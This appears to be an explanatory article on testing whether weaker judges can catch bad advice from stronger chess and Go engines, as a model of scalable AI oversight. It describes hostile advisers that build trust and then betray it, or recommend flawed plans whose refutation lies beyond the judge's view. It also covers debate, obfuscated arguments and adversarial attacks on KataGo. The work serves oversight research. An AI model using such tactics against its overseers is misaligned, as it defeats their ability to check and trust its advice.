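# Using chess and Go engines to test whether weaker judges can spot bad plans

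## How game engines make and score plans

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves and evaluate positions. The strongest have been better than any human player for years, and several are free to download. Researchers who study the oversight of AI systems also use them in experiments. One engine can give a weaker player good and bad advice, a stronger engine can identify which advice was bad, and the experimenter can then count how often the weaker player accepted the bad advice.

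The problem behind such experiments is that in most fields nobody can check how well a reviewer judges plans. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for running an electricity grid that is better than anything the grid's own staff could have devised. Someone still has to approve it, and that reviewer may accept a bad plan or reject a good one. The plan runs only once, its results arrive late and are mixed with the effects of other events, and the rejected alternative is never tried. This also makes it hard to tell whether a new way of presenting plans improves reviewers' judgment.

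Board games avoid most of this. The rules are fixed, every game ends in a result, an experimenter can show the same position to a thousand reviewers, and an engine stronger than the adviser can score a recommended move in seconds. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) chose chess as a model system in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* for related reasons. Programs had definitively passed the best humans by 2005, websites record human decisions in detail (people played over a billion games online in 2019 alone), and an accurate rating system covers players from beginner to world champion. They also noted that superhuman methods may be hard to learn from "or even dangerous for humans to follow", a risk that reviewers of plans also face.

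### How Stockfish searches

The chess engine Stockfish combines a search, which works through possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions where the search stops. It uses these scores to choose moves by the minimax rule, in which White picks the move that leaves the highest score after Black's best reply, and Black picks the move that leaves the lowest score after White's best reply. The engine applies this rule one half-move (or "ply") deep, then two, then three, and so on. Stockfish's FAQ explains that a plain search needs depth 9 to find a mate in five, because the attacker makes five moves and the defender four.

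With 30 legal moves at every turn, eight plies lead to some 650 billion positions, and the FAQ puts the practical limit of a full search at depth 8 or perhaps 10. Stockfish therefore drops most moves that look poor (pruning), searches other doubtful ones less deeply (reductions) and follows important moves such as checks beyond the nominal depth (extensions). At high depths, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per ply on average. Since 1.5 to the power of 50 is about 640 million, a home computer that evaluates millions of positions a second can search to depth 50. Such a search does not examine everything within 50 plies, however, and can even miss a short mate that a full search would have found.

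The evaluation function has changed more than the search. Chess experts once wrote it by hand as a set of rules that gave values to the pieces and their placement. Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of these rules in 2024 and scored positions only with neural networks. The newest release, Stockfish 19 (2026), uses a single network. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, which they had first rescored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine.

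### What a centipawn is worth

Chess engines usually report evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +1.00 (100 centipawns) used to mean that White's advantage was worth about one pawn. Neural networks made scores depend less directly on material, so Stockfish's developers rescaled them. On the new scale, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 means a near-certain draw. The developers fitted the new scale to games that Stockfish played against itself, with one minute per side and 0.6 seconds added per move.

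The curve thus describes what happens when two equal engines play on. Lichess, a free chess site, converts centipawns differently for its human users, and a poster in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes the formula:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

An advantage of 100 centipawns comes to 59% on this formula. On Stockfish's own curve, the side with that advantage wins half the games and draws nearly all the others, which comes to about 75% if a draw counts as half a win. People throw away advantages that an engine would keep, so how much harm bad advice does depends partly on who plays the rest of the game.

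Anyone who uses these scores to grade advice also has to decide how large a drop in score makes a move bad. Stockfish does not label blunders itself, so websites that label them apply their own thresholds to its scores. Because Stockfish's scores have been rescaled, a threshold of 100 centipawns in an older study is not quite equivalent to 100 centipawns today.

### KataGo and points of territory

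In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a Go engine that David Wu first released in 2019, learned the game largely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each candidate move, the chance of winning, the expected final score and the likely owner of each part of the board.

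Monte Carlo tree search then refines these first estimates by making many passes through the tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves that have done well so far, or that the network favours but the search has seldom tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running average for each position along the way. The search tries promising moves more often, and after hundreds or thousands of passes the program generally plays the move it has tried most.

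KataGo's website calls these passes "playouts", which can be confusing because an older sense of the word is playing a position to the end of the game to see who wins. Playouts in that older sense are useful for checking advice because they test a move by its result, provided the players who finish the game are strong enough.

Points of territory are easier to grasp than centipawns. A forecast of +5 means that the player is expected to finish five points ahead. But the same forecast can mean different chances of winning at different stages of the game. A five-point lead is nearly decisive when little remains to play for, but less so in the opening. A win by half a point also counts as much as a win by fifty, so a player in the lead may sensibly give up a few points for safety. An experimenter who counted every lost point as an error would therefore mark some good moves as bad.

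The program is still improving. Version 1.18.2 came out on 30 August 2026, and around the same time, the project began switching its self-play to transformer networks, the architecture used in today's language models. Volunteers' computers have contributed more than 106 million training games to the current run.

### Elo ratings and the distance to the best humans

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

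expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating gap of 300 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.85, a gap of 400 gives 0.91 and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. A draw counts as half a win, so 0.85 could mean 85 wins and 15 losses in a hundred games, or 70 wins and 30 draws. At 800 points, the weaker player can expect the equivalent of about two draws in a hundred games.

Elo ratings for engines and humans can't be compared directly, because they come from separate pools of opponents with no common anchor. Subtracting Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, set in 2014, from the 4000-plus that some rating lists give Stockfish 15.1 therefore doesn't measure the gap between them. To place the engine on the human scale, someone would have to play it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins, which Stockfish's FAQ calls "almost impossible". If the gap were 1,200 points, the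 Elo formula would predict one draw in every 500 games.

Comparisons between engines are easier to make, but they need careful reading because top engines draw so often that a clear advantage can produce a small rating gap. A convincing result of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws works out at only 60 Elo points. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points on its predecessor, which is an expected score of about 0.56, but it won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

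The human comparison is more informative for Go, because the weaker side can take a handicap. In the last famous matches on even terms, Lee Sedol lost 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points at the start, and beat KataGo two games to one, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented as a first for humanity. He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Two stones is a fair first guess at the gap between them under those time limits, though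 three games are too few to settle it.

According to 羊城晚报, when the engine starts a fight or leaves a group of its own stones in apparent danger, its human opponent is almost certain that it has a follow-up ready. This is relevant to advice because the opponent trusts the engine's reputation and acts on that trust before finding the follow-up on the board.

### What counts as a plan

Along with its score, an engine prints a principal variation, the sequence of moves it calculates to be best for both sides. This is only one path through a branching tree, and the opponent may not follow it. A full plan has to include an answer to every reply. If the opponent has 30 replies at each turn, a full plan for one side's next four moves must specify 1 + 30 + 900 + 27,000 moves for that side, nearly 28,000 in all, while the principal variation specifies four. Engines search again after each reply instead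 of writing out a full plan.

In a well-known beginner's trap in chess, White brings out the queen and a bishop and aims both at a weak square beside Black's king. If Black ignores the threat and develops a knight, White gives checkmate on the fourth move. Every move in that line is legal and the mate is real, but the plan is poor because Black can block the queen's attack with a pawn move that also forces the queen to retreat. A reviewer who saw only the winning line would have to think of the pawn move unaided.

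A principal variation avoids this fault because it gives the opponent the best replies the engine could find. But the person who receives it may be unable to carry it out. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models the chance of choosing the best move over the second best as 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)). Here Δ is the difference between the two moves' evaluations, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably notice, which he sets at 100 centipawns for a beginner and 10 for an expert. If a line has eight half-moves and the best move is always 50 centipawns better than the next, the expert finds the whole line with a probability of about 0.95 and the beginner with a probability of about 0.02.

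Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine lines are often too hard for most players to follow. No beginners took part, and the values of Δ₀ are rough estimates, so the exact probabilities should be given little weight. Still, a move can be the best one for an engine and a bad choice for someone who must then play on alone. An experiment on advice has to specify in advance whether the judge is accepting one move or taking over the game.

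### Judge, adviser and reference engine

The experiments need a judge, an adviser and a reference engine. The adviser recommends a move or a plan, and the judge, a weaker human or machine, decides whether to accept it. The difference in strength between the two, usually measured in Elo points, is called the capability gap. The reference engine is stronger than both. Its score for each move, called the reference evaluation, serves as the answer key, and the experimenter hides it from the judge.

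Suppose the reference engine scores the best move at +0.40 and the adviser's move at −1.10. The adviser's move is 150 centipawns worse, so if the experimenter tolerates a loss of only 50, the judge should reject it. The flaw may be an honest mistake by the adviser or one the experimenter planted to test the judge. Over many positions, the detection rate is the share of flawed advice that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound advice rejected. An experimenter needs both rates because a judge who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

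Engines make it easy to produce players of different strengths. KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points, so the same program can serve as the adviser when given little time and as the reference engine when given more. However, a weakened engine is a poor substitute for a weak human player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit on search depth, and found that the stronger versions were generally better at predicting the moves even of fairly weak humans. They instead trained Maia, a set of nine networks, on human games, with one network for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network is best at predicting the moves of players rated near its own band.

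This arrangement closely resembles what AI safety researchers call sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than a non-expert overseer but less capable than an expert. The overseer tries to get good work out of the model without the expert's help, and the expert then grades the result. In the games version, the reference engine replaces the expert. This makes grading fast and cheap, but engine scores contain their own errors, and a chess position is much more clearly defined than a plan for an electricity grid.

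A judge can receive advice through consultancy or debate. In consultancy, a single adviser, who may be wrong or lying, argues for an answer. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case. In chess, an adviser can do this by naming the one reply that the other's line leaves out.

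## Proposals and theory: when should a weaker player trust a stronger adviser?

When an adviser sees much further ahead than the judge, the judge can rarely tell by analysis whether a recommended move is good. The judge has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often advisers of this kind are honest, how much harm a bad move would do in this position, and how the adviser has behaved so far. Most work on how to use that evidence is still theoretical.

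### The chess-oracle proposal

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to prepare for an "oracle", a very powerful AI system that its makers allow only to answer questions. If the oracle's goals differed from theirs, its makers would have to decide which answers were safe to act on. Chess programs already play better than any human, so people could practise on them first.

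The design has four players, all initially machines. The judge, which the proposal calls the advisee, plays against an opponent. The experimenters train one adviser (the friendly oracle) to help the judge win and another (the anti-aligned oracle) to make it lose. At the start of each game, they randomly assign the judge one of the two advisers. The judge knows the probability of getting each but not which one it has. Before every move, the adviser sends a message, which may contain one move, several moves, or moves with reasons.

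Training would follow the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Over millions of games, the judge would learn when to listen, the friendly adviser how to gain the judge's trust, and the hostile adviser how to mislead it. Both advisers would be stronger than the judge because they would have more computing power. The opponent would train separately, against players without advisers, because an opponent that expected the advice would complicate the game and make it a poorer model of asking an oracle about the natural world.

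Without advice, the judge and the opponent should be equally strong, so that any extra wins come from the advice. Using two copies of one program would not guarantee this, because training with advisers would probably change how well the judge plays by itself. The experimenters would have to measure both players' strength again without advisers and adjust how much computing power each one gets. To see whether the advice has any influence, they could also make the judge commit to a move before the advice arrives, and then let it only keep that move or switch to one the adviser had proposed.

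Miller and colleagues wanted hostile advisers to be common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. A judge could then gain from the advice only by telling good messages from bad ones. The critical result would be how low the probability that the adviser is friendly must fall before the judge ignores all advice. In their example, a judge that stops listening below 40% would be a worse sign for the oracle approach than one that stops only below 20%. In a workshop version with the same title, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) added that if players could make no reasonable use of the advisers, the oracle approach would be less likely to work.

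People could take the judge's place once the advisers were trained, and both advisers would then need to understand human players. An obviously bad move would expose the hostile adviser, so it would have to find moves that look good but fail a few moves later. If the opponent misses the refutation, the judge may spot it and stop listening. The hostile adviser could also suggest strong moves to build trust, but these may leave a position the judge can win without help. The friendly adviser may have trouble defending the best move when it looks absurd to a human, because the hostile adviser could offer the same reassurances for a bad one.

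Miller and colleagues acknowledged that practice with chess advisers would not prepare anyone for a system able to manipulate its users into acting against their own interests, and that developers who outwitted a chess program might wrongly conclude that they could handle something far more powerful. Using the same method beyond games would also create hazards. In a simulated bridge-building task, the hostile adviser would learn to design bridges with hidden, catastrophic flaws, and someone might use the plans for a real bridge, maliciously or by mistake. In a simulated biology task, it would in effect search for deadly viruses that look beneficial. Miller and colleagues suggested that experimenters might sometimes have to erase the hostile adviser's strategies before any human saw them.

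Nobody appears to have built the four-player system. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports the closest experiment, with one saboteur hidden among four language-model agents that chose chess moves by vote.

### When advice from a probable enemy is worth taking

The 2020 proposal includes a simple game in which a judge should listen to an adviser who is probably hostile. A prize is behind one of N doors. The adviser knows which one, but the judge doesn't and may open only one door. A judge who guesses wins with probability 1/N. If a friendly adviser always names the right door and a hostile one always names an empty door, a judge who obeys wins with probability p, the chance that the adviser is friendly. Obeying is better than guessing whenever p exceeds 1/N. With ten doors and an adviser who is 80% likely to be hostile,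 obeying doubles the judge's chance from 10% to 20%.

Below 1/N, a clever hostile adviser can make its advice worthless by naming the prize door just often enough that the judge gains nothing by avoiding the named door, so the judge can only guess.

The same reasoning gives a general threshold. Suppose sound advice adds a to the judge's chance of winning, flawed advice subtracts b, and the advice is sound with probability p. Following it changes the chance of winning by

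p × a − (1 − p) × b

on average, which is positive when

p > b / (a + b).

If a is 0.10 and b is 0.30, the judge should follow the advice only when it is more than 75% likely to be sound. In the door game, good advice raises the chance from 1/N to 1, so a is 1 − 1/N, and bad advice lowers it from 1/N to 0, so b is 1/N. The formula then gives the threshold of 1/N.

A chess player in a nearly lost position is in much the same situation as the judge at the doors. If the chance of winning is only 2%, bad advice can reduce it by at most 0.02, and if *a* is still 0.10, the threshold falls to about 17%. Miller and colleagues saw this as a problem, because a judge desperate enough to follow advice blindly shows nothing about how to recognise good advice. They proposed tracking the judge's own estimate of its chances throughout the game. Another remedy was a version of Go in which the judge tries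 to maximise its score, so that bad advice could nearly always make things worse.

The threshold falls for a better reason when the judge can screen advice. A judge with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% accepts 80% of sound advice and 20% of flawed advice, so it gains on average when p × 0.8a exceeds (1 − p) × 0.2b. With the same a and b as before, the threshold drops from 75% to 43%. The figure from the chess-oracle experiment would therefore be hard to interpret on its own. A judge that stops listening below 40% may be poor at screening, or good at screening in a game where mistakes do great harm. An experimenter could tell which by also measuring a and b.

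*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured how much a weaker player gains from a few moves supplied by a stronger one. Two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to an Elo rating of 1500, played each other while a full-strength copy supplied some of White's moves. Each reported average covers a million games. White scored about 0.51 without help, 0.512 with one engine move at a random moment, and 0.585 with five at random moments. When the helper chose its moment by comparing the gain from intervening at once with the expected gain from waiting, one move raised the score to 0.705 and two raised it to 0.822.

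In those games, a was close to zero for a typical move and about 0.19 for a well-timed one. If b stayed at 0.30, the judge would need to be nearly certain of a typical tip but only 61% sure of a well-timed one. Keren didn't test bad advice, so the matching values of b are unknown.

In a real game, p is the probability that this particular tip is sound. This can be much higher than the probability that the adviser is friendly, because a hostile adviser can give good tips nearly all the time and save the flawed one for the position where it does the most damage. A judge who estimates p from the adviser's record will then be most confident just before the harmful tip.

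### How an adviser can prove its good faith

Game theorists distinguish two outcomes when one party doesn't know what type of person it is dealing with. In a separating equilibrium, the types behave differently and so reveal themselves. In a pooling equilibrium, they behave alike, so their behavior doesn't show which type is which. To show that it is friendly, an adviser needs to do something that a hostile one would be unwilling or unable to copy.

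Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a second door game. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The adviser suggests a door, the judge opens one, and they repeat this once. Provided friendly advisers are not too rare, there is an equilibrium in which the friendly adviser names the great prize first, and the judge trusts the second suggestion only if the first door it opened held that prize. A hostile adviser could earn the same trust only by giving away the great prize, and could then use that trust only to keep the judge from the small one.

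In a variation, one of the doors hides a trap that goes off only if the judge opens that door second, and the trap does far more harm than the great prize does good. Giving up the prize is now a cheap way for the hostile adviser to gain trust. The effect is easy to see with ten doors, a great prize worth 10, a small prize worth 1 and a trap that costs 100:

| Hostile adviser's first suggestion | Judge's average total without the trap | Judge's average total with the trap |
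|---|---|---|
| An empty door, after which the judge picks at random | 1.2 | −9.9 |
| The great prize, after which the judge trusts the second suggestion | 10 | −90 |

The hostile adviser prefers the lower total. Without the trap, it names an empty door and reveals that it is hostile. With the trap, it imitates the friendly adviser. No separating equilibrium exists in that case, because the hostile adviser would copy anything that earned trust for the second round. If both types begin with the great prize, the judge learns nothing about the adviser from finding it. With these numbers, the judge should then follow the second suggestion only if the prior probability that the adviser is friendly exceeds 88%.

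Economists had studied the same problem long before. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent can build a reputation by behaving reliably, and in some situations it gains by later betraying that trust. A chess adviser could do the same, because one bad move can outweigh all the good advice that came before it.

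The judge in the door games sees what was behind the first door. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) analyses receivers who get no such feedback before they act. A sender repeatedly observes noisy evidence about a yes-or-no question and reports on it. An honest sender passes the evidence on, while a malevolent one reverses every report. If most reports are yes, either the sender is honest and the answer is yes, or the sender is malevolent and the answer is no. More reports do not help to tell these cases apart. Suppose a judge starts out 60% sure that the adviser is honest and 30% sure that a plan is sound. After endless favourable reports, the judge should still be only 39% sure that the plan is sound.

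Cheng and Hsiaw found that letting receivers pay to check the facts did not remove this equilibrium, but a sender's concern for its reputation could. So in experiments with engines, a judge who learns the result of each tip faces a different problem from one who learns nothing until the end.

### Debate as a single line of play

A judge with two opposed advisers can also have them play against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses Go to explain why this works. A novice cannot judge a move that AlphaZero recommends, but a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to check that the moves were legal and count the score.

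The judge needs to see only one line of play, even though a full plan for just four moves can require nearly 28,000 prepared moves. The claim "White can win from here" means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on to a won position. In the debate, White's advocate chooses White's moves, and Black's advocate chooses the replies most likely to refute the claim. If both play perfectly, White's advocate always has a winning answer when the claim is true, and Black's advocate always has a reply that prevents White from winning when it is false. The line they play therefore leads to the right verdict.

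Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe the gain from debate. A judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) can check one adviser's evidence for any question in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They called this an analogy, since no trained system plays perfectly.

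When advisers are imperfect, the result of one line is evidence, but not proof. A much stronger adviser may win even from the worse side of the argument, which is why the proposal uses two copies of the same system. The result also doesn't show where the loser went wrong. Irving and colleagues noted that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but may be unable to pick out the mistakes, even when they can see the whole game.

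The method fails in a more basic way if the line stops before its result is visible. Suppose White's queen takes a pawn that a black piece defends, and the debate ends there. A judge who counts the pieces sees White a pawn ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. The judge has to evaluate an unfinished position, which is the skill it lacked. A dishonest adviser can exploit this by choosing a line whose refutation comes just after the line stops.

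Irving and colleagues proposed letting an adviser win by showing that the question is too deep to settle. In a debate limited to 100 moves, one adviser might claim that the game will last longer than that. The two would then play, one trying to win quickly and the other to delay. If the one trying to win quickly does so within 100 moves, the claim was false. If not, the judge has good reason to say "I don't know". The judge then avoids a wrong answer but still doesn't have the right one. Debate would be useless if advisers could make this claim succeed on every question.

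Written arguments can create a similar difficulty. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises a problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. The debater on the wrong side builds a long, complicated chain of argument, and the honest debater cannot find a short rebuttal.

### Three advisers, two of them lying

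In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, suggested a chess experiment that needed no new engines. A weak player would get advice from three experts, two of whom were lying, and the experimenter would check whether the player did better with the advice than without it. The experiment was meant to help answer whether people could have AI systems do research on AI alignment (the problem of making such systems pursue the goals their makers intend) when they couldn't tell whether the systems' answers were right.

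A player who picks one of the three advisers at random and always obeys has an honest adviser one time in three. By the trust threshold, this helps on average only if sound advice gains more than twice as much as flawed advice loses. Taking a majority vote doesn't help, because the liars are the majority. When two advisers agree, they may be the two liars, or the honest adviser and a liar who is still building trust. Any improvement has to come from the player's ability to judge the arguments, or from making the advisers expose one another.

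Volunteers soon organised games in this format. In their early discussion, a titled player observed that weak players often miss the best move because it never occurs to them. A liar can therefore truthfully argue that a poor move is better than even worse ones, and never mention the best move. Another volunteer wanted some games with three honest advisers as a control. Good players favour different openings, and a novice who takes one adviser's first move and another's second may end up with an incoherent plan even if nobody lies.

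### A baseline without deception

A forum commenter, Muireall, wanted to start without the lying and ask a simpler question: when can a person identify the better of two engines more efficiently than by having them play each other and counting the wins?

In the proposed experiment, a person first plays a series of games with advice from an engine of about their own strength, which gives a baseline rating for the pair. They then repeat this with stronger and stronger engines. After that, they get advice from two engines at once without knowing which is which. In one version they see only each engine's top moves and scores. In another they also see each engine's lines to a certain depth. In a third they may use the engines however they like, even playing them against each other while their own clock runs. If the person can tell the engines apart, their rating with both should be close to their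 rating with the better one alone.

In a simple model of how skill adds up over a game, a judge comparing two engines on one move would learn almost nothing about which to trust. The model treats a game as 30 separate contests, one per move, and the player with the larger total wins. Over 30 contests the stronger player's edge grows 30-fold, while the effect of luck grows only by the square root of 30, about 5.5. A single move therefore separates players 5.5 times less sharply than a whole game. Muireall took chess ratings to run from about 800 to 3500 and treated 300 points as enough to tell two players apart, which gives about ten levels of strength, a number Muireall called the game's rating depth. On a single move, the ten levels shrink to fewer than two. A player 300 points stronger, who would score 0.85 over whole games, would have the better move only about 57% of the time.

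Rare blunders may decide games instead. Suppose the better adviser blunders on 1% of moves and the worse on 5%. Over 30 moves, the better adviser avoids blunders in 74% of games and the worse in 21%. Yet on 94% of individual moves neither blunders, so the judge sees no difference between them. On the few moves where only one does, a single recommendation can be nearly as informative as a whole game. Guessing also does more harm here. A judge who chooses between the advisers by coin toss on each move avoids blunders in 40% of games, which is closer to the worse adviser's record than to the better one's. If games depended on many small edges, the same judge's results would be about halfway between the two advisers'.

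Muireall thought that real chess was more like the game of rare blunders. Keren's results suggest the same, since one engine move at a random point added almost nothing, while one well-timed move added a great deal. But Keren tested weakened engines, which choose inferior moves partly at random, and human errors may be spread differently over a game.

The design would also show how the capability gap between judge and adviser trades off against the gap between the two advisers. A judge may find it easier to tell an 1800-rated engine from a 2100-rated one than a 2700 from a 3300, even though the second gap is twice as large. There may be a level above which a given judge can only guess. Muireall also wondered whether a judge would tend to side with the worse engine because its moves looked more like the judge's own. Muireall was not keen to run the experiment, though, and doubted that any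 result would change people's minds about the larger questions of AI risk.

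## How far engine scores can serve as an answer key

In an experiment on advice, if the reference engine scores a losing move as sound, the experimenter will count a judge's correct rejection of it as a false alarm. Such errors do little harm if they are rare and scattered, but they do more if they cluster in certain types of position, especially if the adviser makes them too.

### Positions with exact answers

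A small part of chess has a perfect answer key. Endgame tablebases now give the result, assuming the best play by both sides, of every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. Programmers build them backwards, starting from final positions such as checkmates and working out which earlier positions lead to them. The results take into account the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains that the first move these tables list leads to the quickest winning capture, pawn move or mate, rather than the fastest mate, so it can look odd. An experimenter should therefore judge advice by whether it keeps the win or draw, rather than by whether it matches the table's first choice.

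*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that when more pieces are on the board, engines find strong moves but usually can't guarantee that they are correct. The study measured human mistakes only in tablebase positions. Some of these positions occur thousands of times in records of real games, so experimenters can also look up how often people make mistakes in them.

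Tablebases can grade engines too. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested the two engines on endgames with three to five pieces. Without any search, Stockfish threw away the win in 1.47% of winning positions and the draw in 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela's figures were 1.32% and 1.07%. Error rates varied widely by type of endgame. Stockfish's was 0.11% in won endings of queen against bishop but 9.6% in drawn endings of queen against rook. A search of at most 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' errors in the four types of endgame where Sadmine and colleagues tried it. A reference engine that searches millions of positions should do much better still.

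However, more search does not always help. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with a program that solves certain Go endgames exactly by dividing the board into independent areas. The comparison uses 22 textbook problems in which White, to move, can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits (passes through the search tree). As the limit increased to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after a short search but a losing one after a longer search. In another, it never settled on the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits almost all its search effort was going to a losing one.

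KataGo did better on easier positions, choosing a winning move in 98% of 126 positions from perfectly played games. When it had to play such positions out against the exact solver, it won 90.8% of the time. Husna and Müller cite a similar oddity in chess from *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021), where a short search sometimes replaced Leela's correct first choice with a wrong move.

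These results weaken the case for a convenient design that uses the same engine as the adviser, with little time, and as the reference, with more. Extra time makes the engine stronger on average, but in a particular position the adviser may be right and the reference wrong. A fixed tolerance is also risky. Forgiving a loss of one or two points is sensible in the opening, but in the half-point problems it would mean accepting moves that turn wins into losses.

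Answer keys written by human experts contain errors as well. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an exact solver solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known dictionary by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. The problems ask whether a group of stones can avoid capture. An amateur expert selected seven for close study, and the solver's answers differed from the book's in two of them. In one, the book was wrong to give a single correct first move, because the solver proved that another also works. In the other, the book and the solver used different standards of success. The solver's move saved the stones but kept less territory, which the book treats as a failure.

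### Where chess engines can only estimate

For positions outside the tablebases, the usual check on an engine's score is a deeper search. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) collected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero at depth 28, with stable scores at the depths just before. At depth 36, 267 of them (16%) had drifted outside that band. An experimenter who plants flaws worth 150 centipawns can ignore such small shifts, but they leave no reliable answer key for testing whether a judge can choose between two moves 10 centipawns apart.

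Engines occasionally miss something decisive. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela searched 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. It spent 92.5% of that search on a tempting capture and only 7.4% on the check that starts the mate. Stockfish found the mate after about 500 million positions. It therefore helps to compare scores with a second engine that searches differently. In Park's study, Leela agreed with Stockfish on all but one of the 1,661 positions. But the engines are not fully independent, because Stockfish 19's developers used a Leela network to score its training positions.

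Fortresses can cause more persistent scoring errors. A fortress is a defensive arrangement that the other side cannot break, even with extra pieces. Those pieces keep the engine's score high, and deeper search may not lower it because the attacker can keep making safe moves until the search ends. A person can sometimes see at once that the attacker will never break through. If an adviser recommends steering into a fortress as a win, an engine with this weakness may wrongly score the plan as good.

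*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested engines on several sets of chess puzzles. Stockfish 15 solved over 99% of the puzzles in two standard sets but did less well on three harder sets, including one named after the physicist Roger Penrose. The high score is partly circular, because the compilers of the standard sets had used Stockfish to verify the solutions.

The answer key also changes as engines improve. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) revisited two positions that Stockfish 8 had misjudged against AlphaZero and found that later versions of Stockfish assessed them differently. Even a single version may give different answers on different machines if the experimenter limits its time. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) had to recalibrate Stockfish because how well an engine plays at 0.05 seconds a move depends heavily on the chip. Results are much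 easier to repeat if the experimenter names the version, uses a single processor thread, and limits the number of positions the engine searches instead of its time.

### Whole classes of position that Go engines misjudge

The clearest evidence of systematic error comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs could beat the opponent. Its moves led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a smaller group and leave the ring undefended, so the opponent could capture it. Even with 10 million visits a move, KataGo lost 72% of the games. People who learned the strategy could use it without a computer.

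KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved networks (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One attacker used a different trick and beat the strongest network of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits. Another used a larger version of the ring and beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The team also ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker at 65,536 visits.

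One explanation for this weakness was that KataGo's type of neural network evaluated the safety of stones too locally. To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go engine around a transformer. That engine lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it, so changing the architecture did not remove the weakness. KataGo's own move to transformer networks in 2026 therefore does not guarantee that the weakness is gone, and experimenters would need to test the specific network they used.

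These attackers steer games towards strange positions that ordinary players seldom reach. KataGo's blind spot may hardly affect the results for a random sample of positions from human games. It matters much more in an experiment with a hostile adviser, because the adviser has a reason to look for such positions.

### When the adviser and the reference engine share a blind spot

Suppose the adviser recommends leaving a ring of stones undefended, and the reference engine also rates this plan as good. The experiment then labels the advice sound. A judge who sees the danger and rejects the advice is scored as raising a false alarm, while one who trusts the adviser gets credit.

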